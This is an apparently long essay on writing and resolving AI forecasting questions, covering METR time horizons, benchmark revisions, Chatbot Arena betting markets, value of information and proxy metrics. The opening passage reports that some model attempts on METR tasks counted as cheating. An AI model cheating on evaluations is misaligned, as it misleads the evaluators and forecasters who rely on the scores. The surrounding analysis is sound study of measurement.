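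Resolution criteria that specify METR's standard method determine which figure to use, though METR still has to judge which attempts were cheating. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different time horizon even under the same scoring rule.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so the resolver must decide whether an estimate counts when its publisher warns against relying on it. The simplest rule is to accept METR's standard estimate whatever caveats accompany it, provided the criteria include this rule from the start. Excluding such figures could leave forecasts unresolved for the models that people most want to ask about.

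The result wasn't fully independent of the developer either. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and says it didn't change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. A forecasting question that resolves on such a report therefore depends partly on whether the developer allows its publication.

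### When the benchmark changes

The publisher of a benchmark can also revise it while a question is open. The right response depends on whether the revision corrects the old measurement or replaces it with a new one.

In March 2026, METR corrected its method for estimating time horizons, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would lower a reported horizon of 12 hours to 9.6, below a 10-hour threshold. An open question should normally use the corrected figures, because they are better estimates of the same quantity. The resolver should also correct the starting point. For example, if the question is whether the longest horizon will double from 5 hours, and the correction reduces that starting figure to 4, the threshold should drop from 10 hours to 8. But if the question was whether METR would report a figure above 10 hours by a certain date, and METR reported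 12 before then, the question still resolves yes even if METR later corrects the figure to below 10.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, is a harder case. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest group, went from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, or 42 of the 43 problems.

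If those 43 are all corrected versions of problems from the original 50, a resolver can sometimes answer a question about the old set without a new test. Even if Astra had failed all seven missing problems, it would have solved 42 of 50, or 84%, so a question with an 80% threshold can resolve "yes". With a 90% threshold, the answer depends on how Astra would have done on the missing seven. In that case, the resolver should accept the corrected set if the question refers only to "FrontierMath Tier 4", since nobody meant to ask whether a model would reproduce mistakes in the answer key. If the criteria explicitly require the original 50 problems, the resolver should annul the question unless someone has tested the model on them.

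In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software bugs, and automated tests check the fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The company concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well and stopped using it.

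These two faults push the score in opposite directions. The audit implies that about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, have faulty tests. A model has to pass some of them to score above about 84%, and one way to do so is to remember the expected fix from training. Whether any model will reach 90% therefore depends partly on memorization.

Even so, a question that was already open should stay with SWE-bench Verified. The audit didn't change the tasks or the tests, so a score of 90% requires the same performance as it did when people made their forecasts, even though it is weaker evidence of coding ability than they thought. OpenAI's withdrawal matters if the criteria rely on scores that developers report themselves. The resolver could then use scores from an independent tester that runs the benchmark the same way, or annul the question if there isn't one. Moving the 90% threshold to a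 newer coding benchmark would be wrong, because 90% on different problems could be much harder or easier to reach.

Changes to a combined index can be even more disruptive. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines results from several benchmarks into one score. In October 2026, *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reported the most radical change yet to the index's method, which gave a large weight to secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. The scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, although the models had not changed. A question about whether one of them would reach a certain score should be resolved using the old version of the index. If Artificial Analysis no longer calculates that version, the resolver should count any scores it published before the change and annul the question if they don't settle it.

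### Markets on "the best AI model"

Some forecasts are about who will lead rather than how high a score will be. The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have let people bet on which company will have the best AI model on a given date, and they settle the bets using the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Visitors to Chatbot Arena see anonymous answers from different models to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. Contrary Research counts more than 3 million such comparisons.

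The site converts the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that is d points ahead of another should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4% of the votes, so voters may only slightly prefer the "best" model to the next one.

The rules are much narrower than the titles. For Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, a copy of one Polymarket listing, the winner was the company whose model had the highest score on the text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 October 2025. The resolver had to switch off "style control", an adjustment for features such as length and formatting that can win votes regardless of content. If two companies tied, the first in alphabetical order won, so Google would beat xAI. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows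 that Polymarket also ran a December market with style control on. Two markets could therefore resolve to different companies on the same day, using votes from the same website.

Kalshi's 2024 rules, which Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* reproduces, used the leaderboard's rank column, not the underlying score. If models from two companies shared first place, both companies resolved "no". When Kalshi clarified the rule in March 2024, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 were tied for first with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Manifold's own market would instead have resolved each of the tied companies at 50%.

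A company can also lose the lead within days when a competitor releases a new model. One trader on the Manifold page argued that the market "pretty much comes down to timing", since Google and OpenAI were so close that whoever released a model nearest to 31 December would win. Kubinec reports in *Prediction markets* that Google's chance on Kalshi jumped to over 91% shortly after it released Gemini 3 in late 2025. Polymarket traders then gave Google a 65% chance of leading at the end of June 2026. But by late June, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were ahead, according to Feedbagel's *Which AI Model Will Top the Chatbot Arena Leaderboard on June 27?*.

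The most serious published criticism of the leaderboard concerns private testing. Critics found that a few large developers could try several unreleased versions of a model on the site and withdraw the scores they didn't like. This favors those developers even if all the votes are honest. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each score has a typical random error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 7.7 points too high on average, because the company picked the luckiest version. Another common objection is that people vote for the answer they like, which may not be the correct one.

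The operators have replied that every developer is welcome to submit models for testing, and that a company that submits fewer hasn't been treated unfairly. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favoritism, but it doesn't remove the statistical bias. Basing the public score only on votes cast after the company has chosen a version would remove it. Someone betting on the leaderboard can account for the bias in their forecast, but it matters more to anyone using the result as evidence about which company has the most capable model.

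### Clauses that protect a question

Most of these problems are avoidable if the author decides in advance what will happen when the test changes. The ARC-AGI-3 question could become:

*Will ARC Prize publish a score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3, using its Standard harness, for an AI model released in 2026?*

- Version: only scores on the semi-private games count, under the scoring rule in force when the question opens. If ARC Prize corrects errors without changing what it measures, the resolver uses the corrected scores. A successor such as an "ARC-AGI-4" doesn't count.
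- Harness: only results that ARC Prize labels "Standard harness" count, at any reasoning setting and any cost. If ARC Prize gives that harness new memory features or tools, results from the changed harness don't count.
- Evaluator: ARC Prize must have run the test itself. Scores from developers, entries on the community leaderboard and results marked "preview" don't count.
- Dates: the model must be publicly available by 31 December 2026, and ARC Prize must publish the score by 31 January 2027.
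- Fallback source: if the leaderboard is unavailable, the resolver uses ARC Prize's written announcements and then archived copies of its pages. If ARC Prize stops running this test before the deadline and has published no qualifying score, the resolver annuls the question.

The extra month is there because ARC Prize allows itself up to 30 days after a model's release to publish a score. Without the extra month, a model released in mid-December could pass the threshold but get its score too late to count.

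The fallback clause needs particular care, and Polymarket has used different ones for the same leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. If the leaderboard disappears for good, the rule in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* allows "another resolution source" but doesn't name one, so somebody would have to choose it after people had bet on the outcome. Under the rule in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, the market would resolve "no".

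Resolving "no" if the leaderboard closes is a clear rule, but it mixes a forecast about the models with one about the leaderboard. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 60% chance of reaching the required score if the leaderboard survives, and gives the leaderboard a 10% chance of closing before any model reaches it. She should then report 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. If the resolver would annul the question instead, she should report 60%, her forecast for the models alone.

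Under the revised criteria, Astra's 62.7% leaves the question open and its 99.9% doesn't count. A question writer who cares more about what the models can do with their developers' own software could add a second question that replaces "Standard harness" with "Provider Adapter harness". That question would have resolved "yes" on 3 September.

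## How much a proxy says about the thing meant

The revised ARC-AGI-3 question is clear enough for anyone to resolve, but people are mainly interested in what performance on its turn-based games implies, such as whether AI systems will soon do most of the work of AI research. As with searches and hype, a good Brier score on the proxy doesn't show that the forecaster is right about that connection.

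### Two conditional probabilities

Let T be the target and M the event that resolves the proxy question "yes", such as a score above 90%. A forecaster's probability for the target is

P(T) = P(M) × P(T|M) + P(not M) × P(T|not M),

where P(T|M) is the probability of the target if M happens, and P(T|not M) is its probability if M doesn't. These two conditional probabilities make up the link from proxy to target.

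Suppose that two forecasters both give M a 30% chance but disagree about the link. The numbers are invented.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of M | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of T if M happens | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of T if M doesn't happen | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of T overall | 26% | 31% |

The last row comes from the formula. For A it is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.26, and for B it is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31.

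A and B will get the same Brier score on M, 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. But learning whether M happens widens their disagreement about T. The gap between them grows from 5 percentage points to 40 if M happens. If M doesn't happen, the gap grows to 10 points, and B becomes the more doubtful of the two.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly M would count as evidence for T. It is the probability of M if T is true divided by the probability of M if T is false, so a ratio of 1 would mean that M is no evidence about T. For A, the probability that M and T both happen is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, so the probability of M if T is true is 0.12/0.26 = 0.46. The probability that M happens without T is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, so the probability of M if T is false is 0.18/0.74 = 0.24. The ratio is about 1.9. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 8.9 for B.

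### Value of information

The likelihood ratio leaves out how likely M is to happen. Very strong evidence is of little use to a forecaster who will almost certainly never see it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, combine the two considerations in a measure called value of information. It is the average distance that the answer to a question would move someone's probability for the target:

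VOI = P(M) × D(P(T|M), P(T)) + P(not M) × D(P(T|not M), P(T)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The most valuable thing anyone could learn is whether T itself will happen. Learning that would be worth

−P(T) log P(T) − (1 − P(T)) log(1 − P(T)),

which is also the usual measure of how uncertain the forecaster is about T. Dividing VOI by this maximum gives the share of that uncertainty which the proxy question should remove on average. For A the share is 3.6%, and for B it is 39%. B therefore has good reason to follow the ARC-AGI-3 question, while A could almost ignore it.

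McCaslin and colleagues also measure how much a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. The expected reduction can be negative, as it is for A and B. Two people who want to settle an argument with a bet should first check whether it is negative for their question.

### The conditional trees study

The study used these measures to look for good questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which it defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. Hardly anyone would be left to score the forecasts if that happened, so forecasters need to use earlier events as proxies.

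Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers held interviews of about an hour with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They first asked for the person's probability of extinction, then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would greatly raise that probability. They then asked the same about later dates. A chain of such events, with a probability at each step, is called a conditional tree. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their answers led to one of the best questions.

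The team turned the answers into 75 questions with full resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, and the team used these ratings, and those of colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes per question, while 11 experts each answered a random few. The superforecasters ended up rating 13 of the 75 questions and 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The table gives the average share of uncertainty about extinction that some of these questions would remove.

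| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, travel, the internet or housing | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and, on tests and in experts' opinion, aligned with human intentions | 0.37% | 14.71% |
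| Before 2030, an AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet (from the platforms) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence by 2040 (from the platforms) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| By 2030, AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm and almost nothing from asking about AI shopping. The experts learned most from asking whether an aligned AGI would exist, and least from the Turing test bet, even though it was among the most popular questions on the platforms. The superforecasters began with an average probability of extinction of 0.25%, and the experts began with 17%.

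Most of the numbers are very small. Even the best question for 2030 would leave the superforecasters with over 96% of their uncertainty. On average, they said their estimate of the risk would rise 13-fold if the event in that question happened. But P(M) × P(T|M) can't exceed P(T), so a forecaster whose estimate would rise that much can't consistently give the event more than a 1 in 13 chance. This limits how much uncertainty the question can be expected to remove.

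Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that result could easily be chance. The comparison also somewhat favored the interview questions, because the same eight superforecasters had helped select them, while the platforms had never tried to find questions informative about extinction.

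With so few raters, one person's strong opinion could push a question to the top, as happened with the question about people being cut off from money and voting. Every question had at least one rater who would learn little or nothing from it. The quick first round was also a poor filter. The experts ranked the shopping question second among those for 2030, though the researchers had picked it at random from the bottom half of the list.

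The more basic limitation is that value of information describes what people expect to learn, given what they already believe. If a superforecaster is wrong about the link between AI revenue and extinction, her rating of the revenue question is wrong too. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

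*Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* names irrelevant questions as one of two obstacles that keep organizations from using forecasting methods, and proposes networks of conditional probabilities as a remedy. The other obstacle is cost, and the conditional trees study needed more than 20 interviews and 75 fully written questions to find a handful of useful ones. Some of those would also be hard to resolve. For example, the question about a million deaths depends on an expert panel deciding whether the world's response had reduced the risk of similar events.

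### Ways to lose the link

*Best practices for question writing*, part of a dictionary for AI forecasters, lists several ways a question can fail to capture what its author meant. Each affects a different part of the formula.

A spurious resolution satisfies a question's wording but not its intention. The dictionary's example is a question about whether any government would nationalize an AI lab by 2024. If the United States took over Ford to protect car manufacturing, the question might resolve "yes" because Ford has a research division for self-driving cars. Another question was about deadly incidents in the South China Sea, where several countries have rival claims. A warship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have counted.

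Loopholes like these lower P(T|M). Suppose B notices that loose wording adds a 15% chance of a spurious "yes", on top of the 30% chance of a genuine one, and that a spurious "yes" would leave the target at 10%. The probability of the target given a "yes" is then

(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.10) / 0.45 = 0.57,

down from 0.80. Nothing has changed in B's view of AI, but the question has become much less useful to her.

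A trivial pathway is a cause that decides the answer without involving the thing of interest. One question asked when an AI would play the game Angry Birds better than any human without hardcoded knowledge. It was presumably meant to track how fast AI was learning to reason about physical objects. But the annual competition attracted little interest, and its results had become worse in some years, so the answer depended on whether anyone with enough money and skill would enter. Forecasts of how efficiently an AI would learn the video game Dota 2 likewise depended on whether OpenAI would build another agent for it. In such cases P(T|M) and P(T|not M) are close together, and a "no" especially gives almost no evidence about what AI could do.

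The third problem the dictionary describes is a badly chosen threshold. Asking whether global investment in AI research would exceed $100 trillion in 2020 had no value because everybody knew it wouldn't, while a threshold between $30 billion and $100 billion might have been interesting. Thresholds can also be too strict. A question about when machines could do 100% of jobs might have a very different answer from one about 99.999%, because a few odd occupations are hard to automate for uninteresting reasons.

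The value of information depends heavily on how likely M is. If B kept her two conditional probabilities but M had a 1% chance instead of 30%, the share of her uncertainty that the question removes would fall from 39% to about 4%. The dictionary recommends choosing thresholds that make the answer as uncertain as possible. This is a good rule for choosing among versions of the same question, but it can't identify a relevant question, because an irrelevant one, such as how a coin will land, can also be as uncertain as possible.

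### Job cuts at DeepMind

In late 2019, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, asked the speakers at one of its conferences for topics that participants could forecast. The economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that excitement about AI resembled earlier booms, suggested a 20% fall in the number of employees at the AI company DeepMind over the next year. Some people took this as his prediction, and one offered to bet against him. Hanson explained that he had chosen the topic because few others were both relevant to what he had discussed and checkable within a year.

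The number is easier to check than whether a boom is ending, but its relevance was harder to agree on. One commenter noted that the co-founder in charge of DeepMind's applied work had just left for Google. He thought that if DeepMind cut its applied staff and went back to pure research, this would be little evidence of a downturn, but that cuts among researchers would be very interesting.

Another commenter argued nearly the opposite. In a boom, companies try to apply the latest method to everything. When that mostly fails, they stop applying it and go looking for new methods, so a retreat from applications into research is what the start of an AI winter would look like. (An AI winter is a period when interest in AI and funding for it collapse, as happened in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s.)

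The two could have agreed on the probability of a 20% fall and still drawn different conclusions. Separate questions about research and applied staff would have helped, because each had said which kind of cut he would take seriously. If Google had absorbed some of DeepMind's teams, the original question would have produced a misleading "yes" without anyone losing a job in AI.

### Half the investment

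In 2023, a researcher in AI governance used a more careful proxy for an AI winter, which he defined as a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI. He reasoned that a winter requires a fall in funding as well as in enthusiasm, and he gave a 5% chance of such a winter by 2030.

One reader objected that the internet would probably have met the same definition when the dot-com bubble burst. Few people would call 2002 to 2010 an "internet winter", because internet use kept growing while investors learned what they could and couldn't profit from. The reader put the chance of a 50% fall in AI investment above 30%, but expected many people to think it unfair to call that a winter.

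The researcher replied that he had made the definition loose on purpose. He was arguing against someone who thought a winter was coming, and wanted to show that it was unlikely even on a generous definition. The logic is sound if every real winter includes a 50% fall. In that case P(T|not M) is zero, and

P(T) = P(M) × P(T|M),

which can't be larger than P(M). Someone who gives the fall in investment 5% must give a real winter 5% or less. The same definition works badly in the other direction, since a 50% fall could come from a recession or a burst bubble while the technology kept improving.

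The reader's second objection is harder to answer. He thought the most likely outcome was an "AI autumn", in which investment stays steady and many people use AI for what it does well, but advances slow down and the hype fades. Anyone using "winter" to describe the pace of progress or the mood around AI would count this as a large part of what they meant, and the investment figure would miss it completely. For them, P(T|not M) is well above zero, so the 5% is no longer an upper limit.

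The formula also assumes that T either happens or doesn't. In 2019, another writer forecast whether AI would decline over the next five years or so, and gave a 10% chance to a clear yes, 40% to a clear no and 50% to an ambiguous answer. In the ambiguous case, a sharp proxy would have given him a definite result even though the target question had no clear answer.

### Tests that somebody has to run

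Some proxies consist of several tests at once. A well-known example is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which requires one unified system to meet four conditions:

- It can reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges question the system in writing and try to tell it from a human.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.
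- It does as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Critics say forecasters answering the question are predicting whether these criteria will be met, not whether general intelligence will arrive. Defenders reply that the four tasks are so different that a single system able to do all of them, without special training for each, could probably do many other things too. This is a reasonable case for a high P(T|M). But adding conditions makes a "no" less informative, because a system might be general in every way that matters and still lack one of the four results.

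An AI system might lack a Loebner Silver Prize because nobody ran the test. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, the competition is no longer held, and its last edition, in 2019, had a very different format without judges. Metaculus had to resolve its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) as "ambiguous". The question about weakly general AI can still be resolved because it accepts an equivalent test, but somebody has to organize one. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* considers this test the hardest of the question's four conditions because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is also hard to check, because outsiders can rarely inspect what a leading model has trained on.

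This is another example of the trivial pathway. A commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible*, writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, suggested that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when someone would find it worthwhile to build one. The discussion also includes a joke that a text system might fall short only because it couldn't play Montezuma's Revenge.

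At the end of August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was 19 April 2027. Two months later it was 17 October 2027, and by late July 2026 Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028. AI systems improved a great deal over those eleven months, so the later date is unlikely to mean that general AI had become more distant. Forecasters may have revised their views of the technology, but they may also have noticed that no company was in a hurry to have its AI play the 1984 Atari game that the question requires.

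The Metaculus question's older title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, adds to the confusion. Anyone who quoted the question's median as the date of AGI was reading far more into its four tests than the current title implies.

### Lifland and Erdil on benchmarks

Forecasters disagree most about how well benchmarks track the thing meant. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has put his median for AGI at around 2031. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expected full automation of remote work to take about 20 years when he wrote *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Epoch AI describes how the two interpret benchmarks as a crucial difference between them. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades if they think the scores are weak evidence of how close it is.

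Lifland forecasts when AI will make progress in AI algorithms about five times faster. He starts from RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR, and extrapolates the trend to estimate when AI will reach the top of that benchmark. He doesn't claim that a high score means AI has automated research. Real research involves much longer tasks, slower and vaguer feedback, and very large codebases, and the AI would also have to become much cheaper or faster than people. He estimates how long each of these gaps will take to close, allows for gaps he hasn't thought of, and finds it quite plausible that the speedup will arrive by the end of 2028.

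This method is attractive because people can measure at least part of the path and build harder benchmarks for the gaps as they go. Lifland admits that estimating the time needed to close the gaps is the most important step and depends on many judgement calls. People who share his view add that experts have often named something language models would never do, and the models have then done it a year or two later.

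A critic objected that RE-Bench tests fairly straightforward engineering, so if AGI requires new concepts, machines could take over that engineering without speeding up the development of those concepts. Lifland accepted that his method would be of little use if progress depended on new paradigms that benchmark trends couldn't predict, but he doubted that it did.

Erdil asks which trend to extrapolate when forecasting the automation of remote work. No benchmark measures the ability to automate it, and he thinks many forecasts of short timelines extrapolate a vague sense of how impressive AI has become. He prefers revenue, because it reflects what customers and companies will pay for, and in particular that of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips. As the endpoint, he uses the total pay for jobs people can do from home, which he estimates at about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States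 and about $20 trillion worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

He also offers a reason why benchmark scores could rise faster than usefulness. Some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. By his estimate, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at multi-step jobs such as researching a report. His most telling evidence is that AI companies' revenue per chip had stayed roughly constant since the release of ChatGPT, at around $10,000 a year per Nvidia H100 or equivalent, even though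 the models had become much more capable.

Revenue also has weaknesses as a proxy for automation. Nvidia's sales include chips that companies buy in the hope of future demand, so sales can rise before any work is automated. The $20 trillion threshold depends on AI earning about as much as the workers it replaces. If competition drove the price of the same work down to a tenth of the wages, full automation would bring in only $2 trillion.

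Evidence since then supports parts of both positions. According to Epoch AI, the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts, although the test covered only five of the seven problems. This fits the first stage of Lifland's forecast. Epoch AI also warns that the problems are tidy and give quick feedback, so a high score doesn't show that AI can automate research, which is close to Erdil's complaint. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, which counts against the slowdown Erdil expected, though one year of data isn't enough to settle a twenty-year forecast.

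Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* warns against relying on AI's present abilities. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne expected automation to depend on whether programmers could plan explicitly for every contingency, but generative AI later proved them wrong. Lists of gaps between today's benchmarks and real research, or of jobs that seem too messy for machines, could become outdated in the same way.

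Another RE-Bench score would do little to reduce the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil, since they disagree about what it means. A question about one of the gaps should do more, such as whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system working alone will complete a set of projects that each take an engineer a month in a large existing codebase. A "no" would be a serious problem for Lifland's timeline, while a "yes" should presumably change Erdil's view too, because he thinks the existing benchmarks leave out long and messy projects.

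## How the choice of metric brings in the forecaster's judgement

Somebody has to decide what a benchmark score or a search index means for the target, and that person is often the forecaster. Yet people often choose a number precisely to keep the forecaster's opinion out. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The metric is objective, because anyone who looks it up gets the same figure.
2. The metric settles the forecast.
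3. Therefore the forecast is free of the forecaster's opinion.

Premise 1 is close to true for a good metric. With careful criteria, two strangers can read nearly the same figure from Google Trends. Premise 2 is true if "the forecast" means the question as written. If it means what the forecaster set out to predict, such as a decline in talk about AGI, the argument also needs the premise that searches for AGI can serve as a proxy for talk about it. The forecaster supplies that premise from her own view of how the proxy relates to the target, since no chart contains it.

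The argument shows only that the forecaster's opinion can't change the resolution once she has published her criteria. This is useful, but her judgement still affects which criteria she chooses. In premise 1, "objective" describes how the number is read, but the conclusion applies the word to the whole forecast.

The argument does hold for people who care about the metric itself. Someone who forecasts Nvidia's revenue because she owns Nvidia shares doesn't need it to be a proxy for anything else. But hardly anyone cares about the search index for "artificial general intelligence" in that way.

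### Seven choices

Anyone who turns Toews's prediction about AGI discourse into a question has to make at least seven choices. The table gives two defensible options for each.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Google searches | Newspaper articles |
| Variant | The exact phrase "artificial general intelligence" | Google's topic for AGI |
| Place | Worldwide | United States |
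| Period | All of 2026 against all of 2025 | December 2026 against December 2025 |
| Threshold | Any fall | A fall of at least 20% |
| Source | Google Trends | A marketing tool's estimate of search volume |
| Exceptions | None | Leave out weeks when a model launch drives searches |

If newspaper articles offer as many options as searches do, this makes 2⁷ = 128 possible questions. Most of the choices depend on what Toews meant. He names the heads of four American companies, which is a reason to measure American searches. Leaving out launch weeks sounds sensible if people are only searching for the new product in those weeks. But if a launch gets everyone talking about AGI again, then Toews was wrong, and leaving out those weeks would hide his mistake.

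The choice of variant can matter even when everyone agrees on the quantity. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading AI company's annualized revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a full year) grows from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion a year later. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* sets a threshold of $45 billion for annual revenue in 2026. A company that grew at a steady percentage rate from $18 billion to $55 billion would take in only about $33 billion during the calendar year, so it could follow the scenario exactly and still miss the threshold.

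Changing only the period measured can reverse the answer. Suppose search interest in AGI follows these invented figures, and each December's figure equals the average for its quarter.

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 60 | 54 | 46 | 40 | 50 |
| 2026 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 45 |

Two clearly worded questions about the same chart can resolve differently. "Will average search interest in AGI be lower in 2026 than in 2025?" resolves "yes" because the average falls from 50 to 45, but "Will search interest in AGI be lower in December 2026 than in December 2025?" resolves "no" because interest rises from 40 to 48. A forecaster who gave 70% to each would score 0.09 on the yearly question and 0.49 on the December one.

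Both wordings are reasonable. The yearly average uses all the data, so one busy week has little effect on it. In this example, though, it falls only because interest was so high in early 2025, even though interest rises in every quarter of 2026. If interest had stayed at 40 throughout 2026, the yearly average would have fallen by 20%, enough for a "yes" even with the stricter threshold, although interest had not changed since December 2025. The December comparison avoids this problem, but a single product launch could determine its result. Toews did not specify a baseline, so his text is compatible with both.

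Two prediction markets on whether the AI bubble will pop differ even more. Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* (2025) resolves "yes" only if a fund that holds seven large technology companies falls by at least 35% within ten trading days. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* resolves "yes" if the same seven stocks have a sustained fall of 20% within three months, or if the Nasdaq-100 share index falls 15% and major financial media blame an AI bubble. The rules for the 20% market exclude crashes with unrelated causes, while the creator of the 35% market ignores causes. If the stocks lost half their value at a steady rate over six months, they would fall only about 5% in any ten trading days. The 35% market would then resolve "no", and the 20% market would resolve "yes" unless the crash had nothing to do with AI.

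The creator first set the threshold at a 20% fall, but a trader objected that this would only take the price back to where it had been three months earlier. Another trader was willing to accept 30% or 40%, so the creator chose 35%. One critic preferred to drop the ten-day limit and require that prices stay low for a year, since the fall in technology shares after 2000 was slow and lasting. The creator replied that a bubble "popping" suggests something quick.

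### Picking questions that are easy to win

Choosing the metric also lets a forecaster improve her score without getting better at forecasting. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest probabilities but not the choice of a hard question. If she honestly reports a probability p, her expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.02 at 98%.

Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score of 70 at the end of the year, with a standard deviation of 5. She would give a 50% chance that the score will exceed 70 and a 98% chance that it will exceed 60. If she asks the second question, she can expect an excellent result, even though her knowledge is the same. She may also prefer quantities with smooth trends, such as total computing power, over ones that jump, such as the number of scientific discoveries made with AI. She needn't be cheating to do this, since people who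 forecast by extrapolating trends naturally look for quantities that suit their method.

Readers of a track record should check who set the thresholds. In a discussion about professional forecasters, one commenter worried that a forecasting firm could build a reputation by learning to ask questions that look harder than they are. Another replied that this is less practical when clients write the questions. Comparing forecasters only on questions that all of them answered also removes most of this advantage.

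A set of predictions can be selective even when nobody is trying to win. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025) leaves out the scenario's predictions about capital spending and electricity use, because its creator wasn't sure how easily anyone could assess them for private companies. That rule is sensible for a market, but it means the remaining predictions are not a random sample of those in the scenario.

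### A bet on an AI market crash

Each side of a bet has good reason to reject the other's easy questions. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one such bet. If the market crashed by the end of 2026, Marcus Abramovitch would pay Remmelt $25,000. Otherwise Remmelt would pay Abramovitch $5,000. Remmelt needed at least a 16.7% (5/30) chance of winning to break even. He thought he had about 25%, which made the bet worth $2,500 to him on average. Abramovitch, an experienced trader, put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, so he expected to gain $3,800.

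They found it much harder to agree on what a crash was. When Remmelt first looked for someone to bet against, he asked whether it should mean a 40% slump in venture investment in AI start-ups, a 30% slump in chatbot subscriptions, or data-center companies failing to cover their debts, or whether the forum's readers should decide by majority vote. In their comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the two describe the measures they discussed next.

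| Measure | Who wanted it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital deals in AI and machine learning | Remmelt | Interest rates, tariffs or the wider market could move it |
| Size of the next funding round at OpenAI or Anthropic | Remmelt | A company might simply raise a small extra amount |
| Anthropic's valuation | Each attributes it to the other | Executives would avoid accepting a lower price unless forced to |
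| Share of start-ups at Y Combinator that work on AI | Abramovitch | Y Combinator might react too late |

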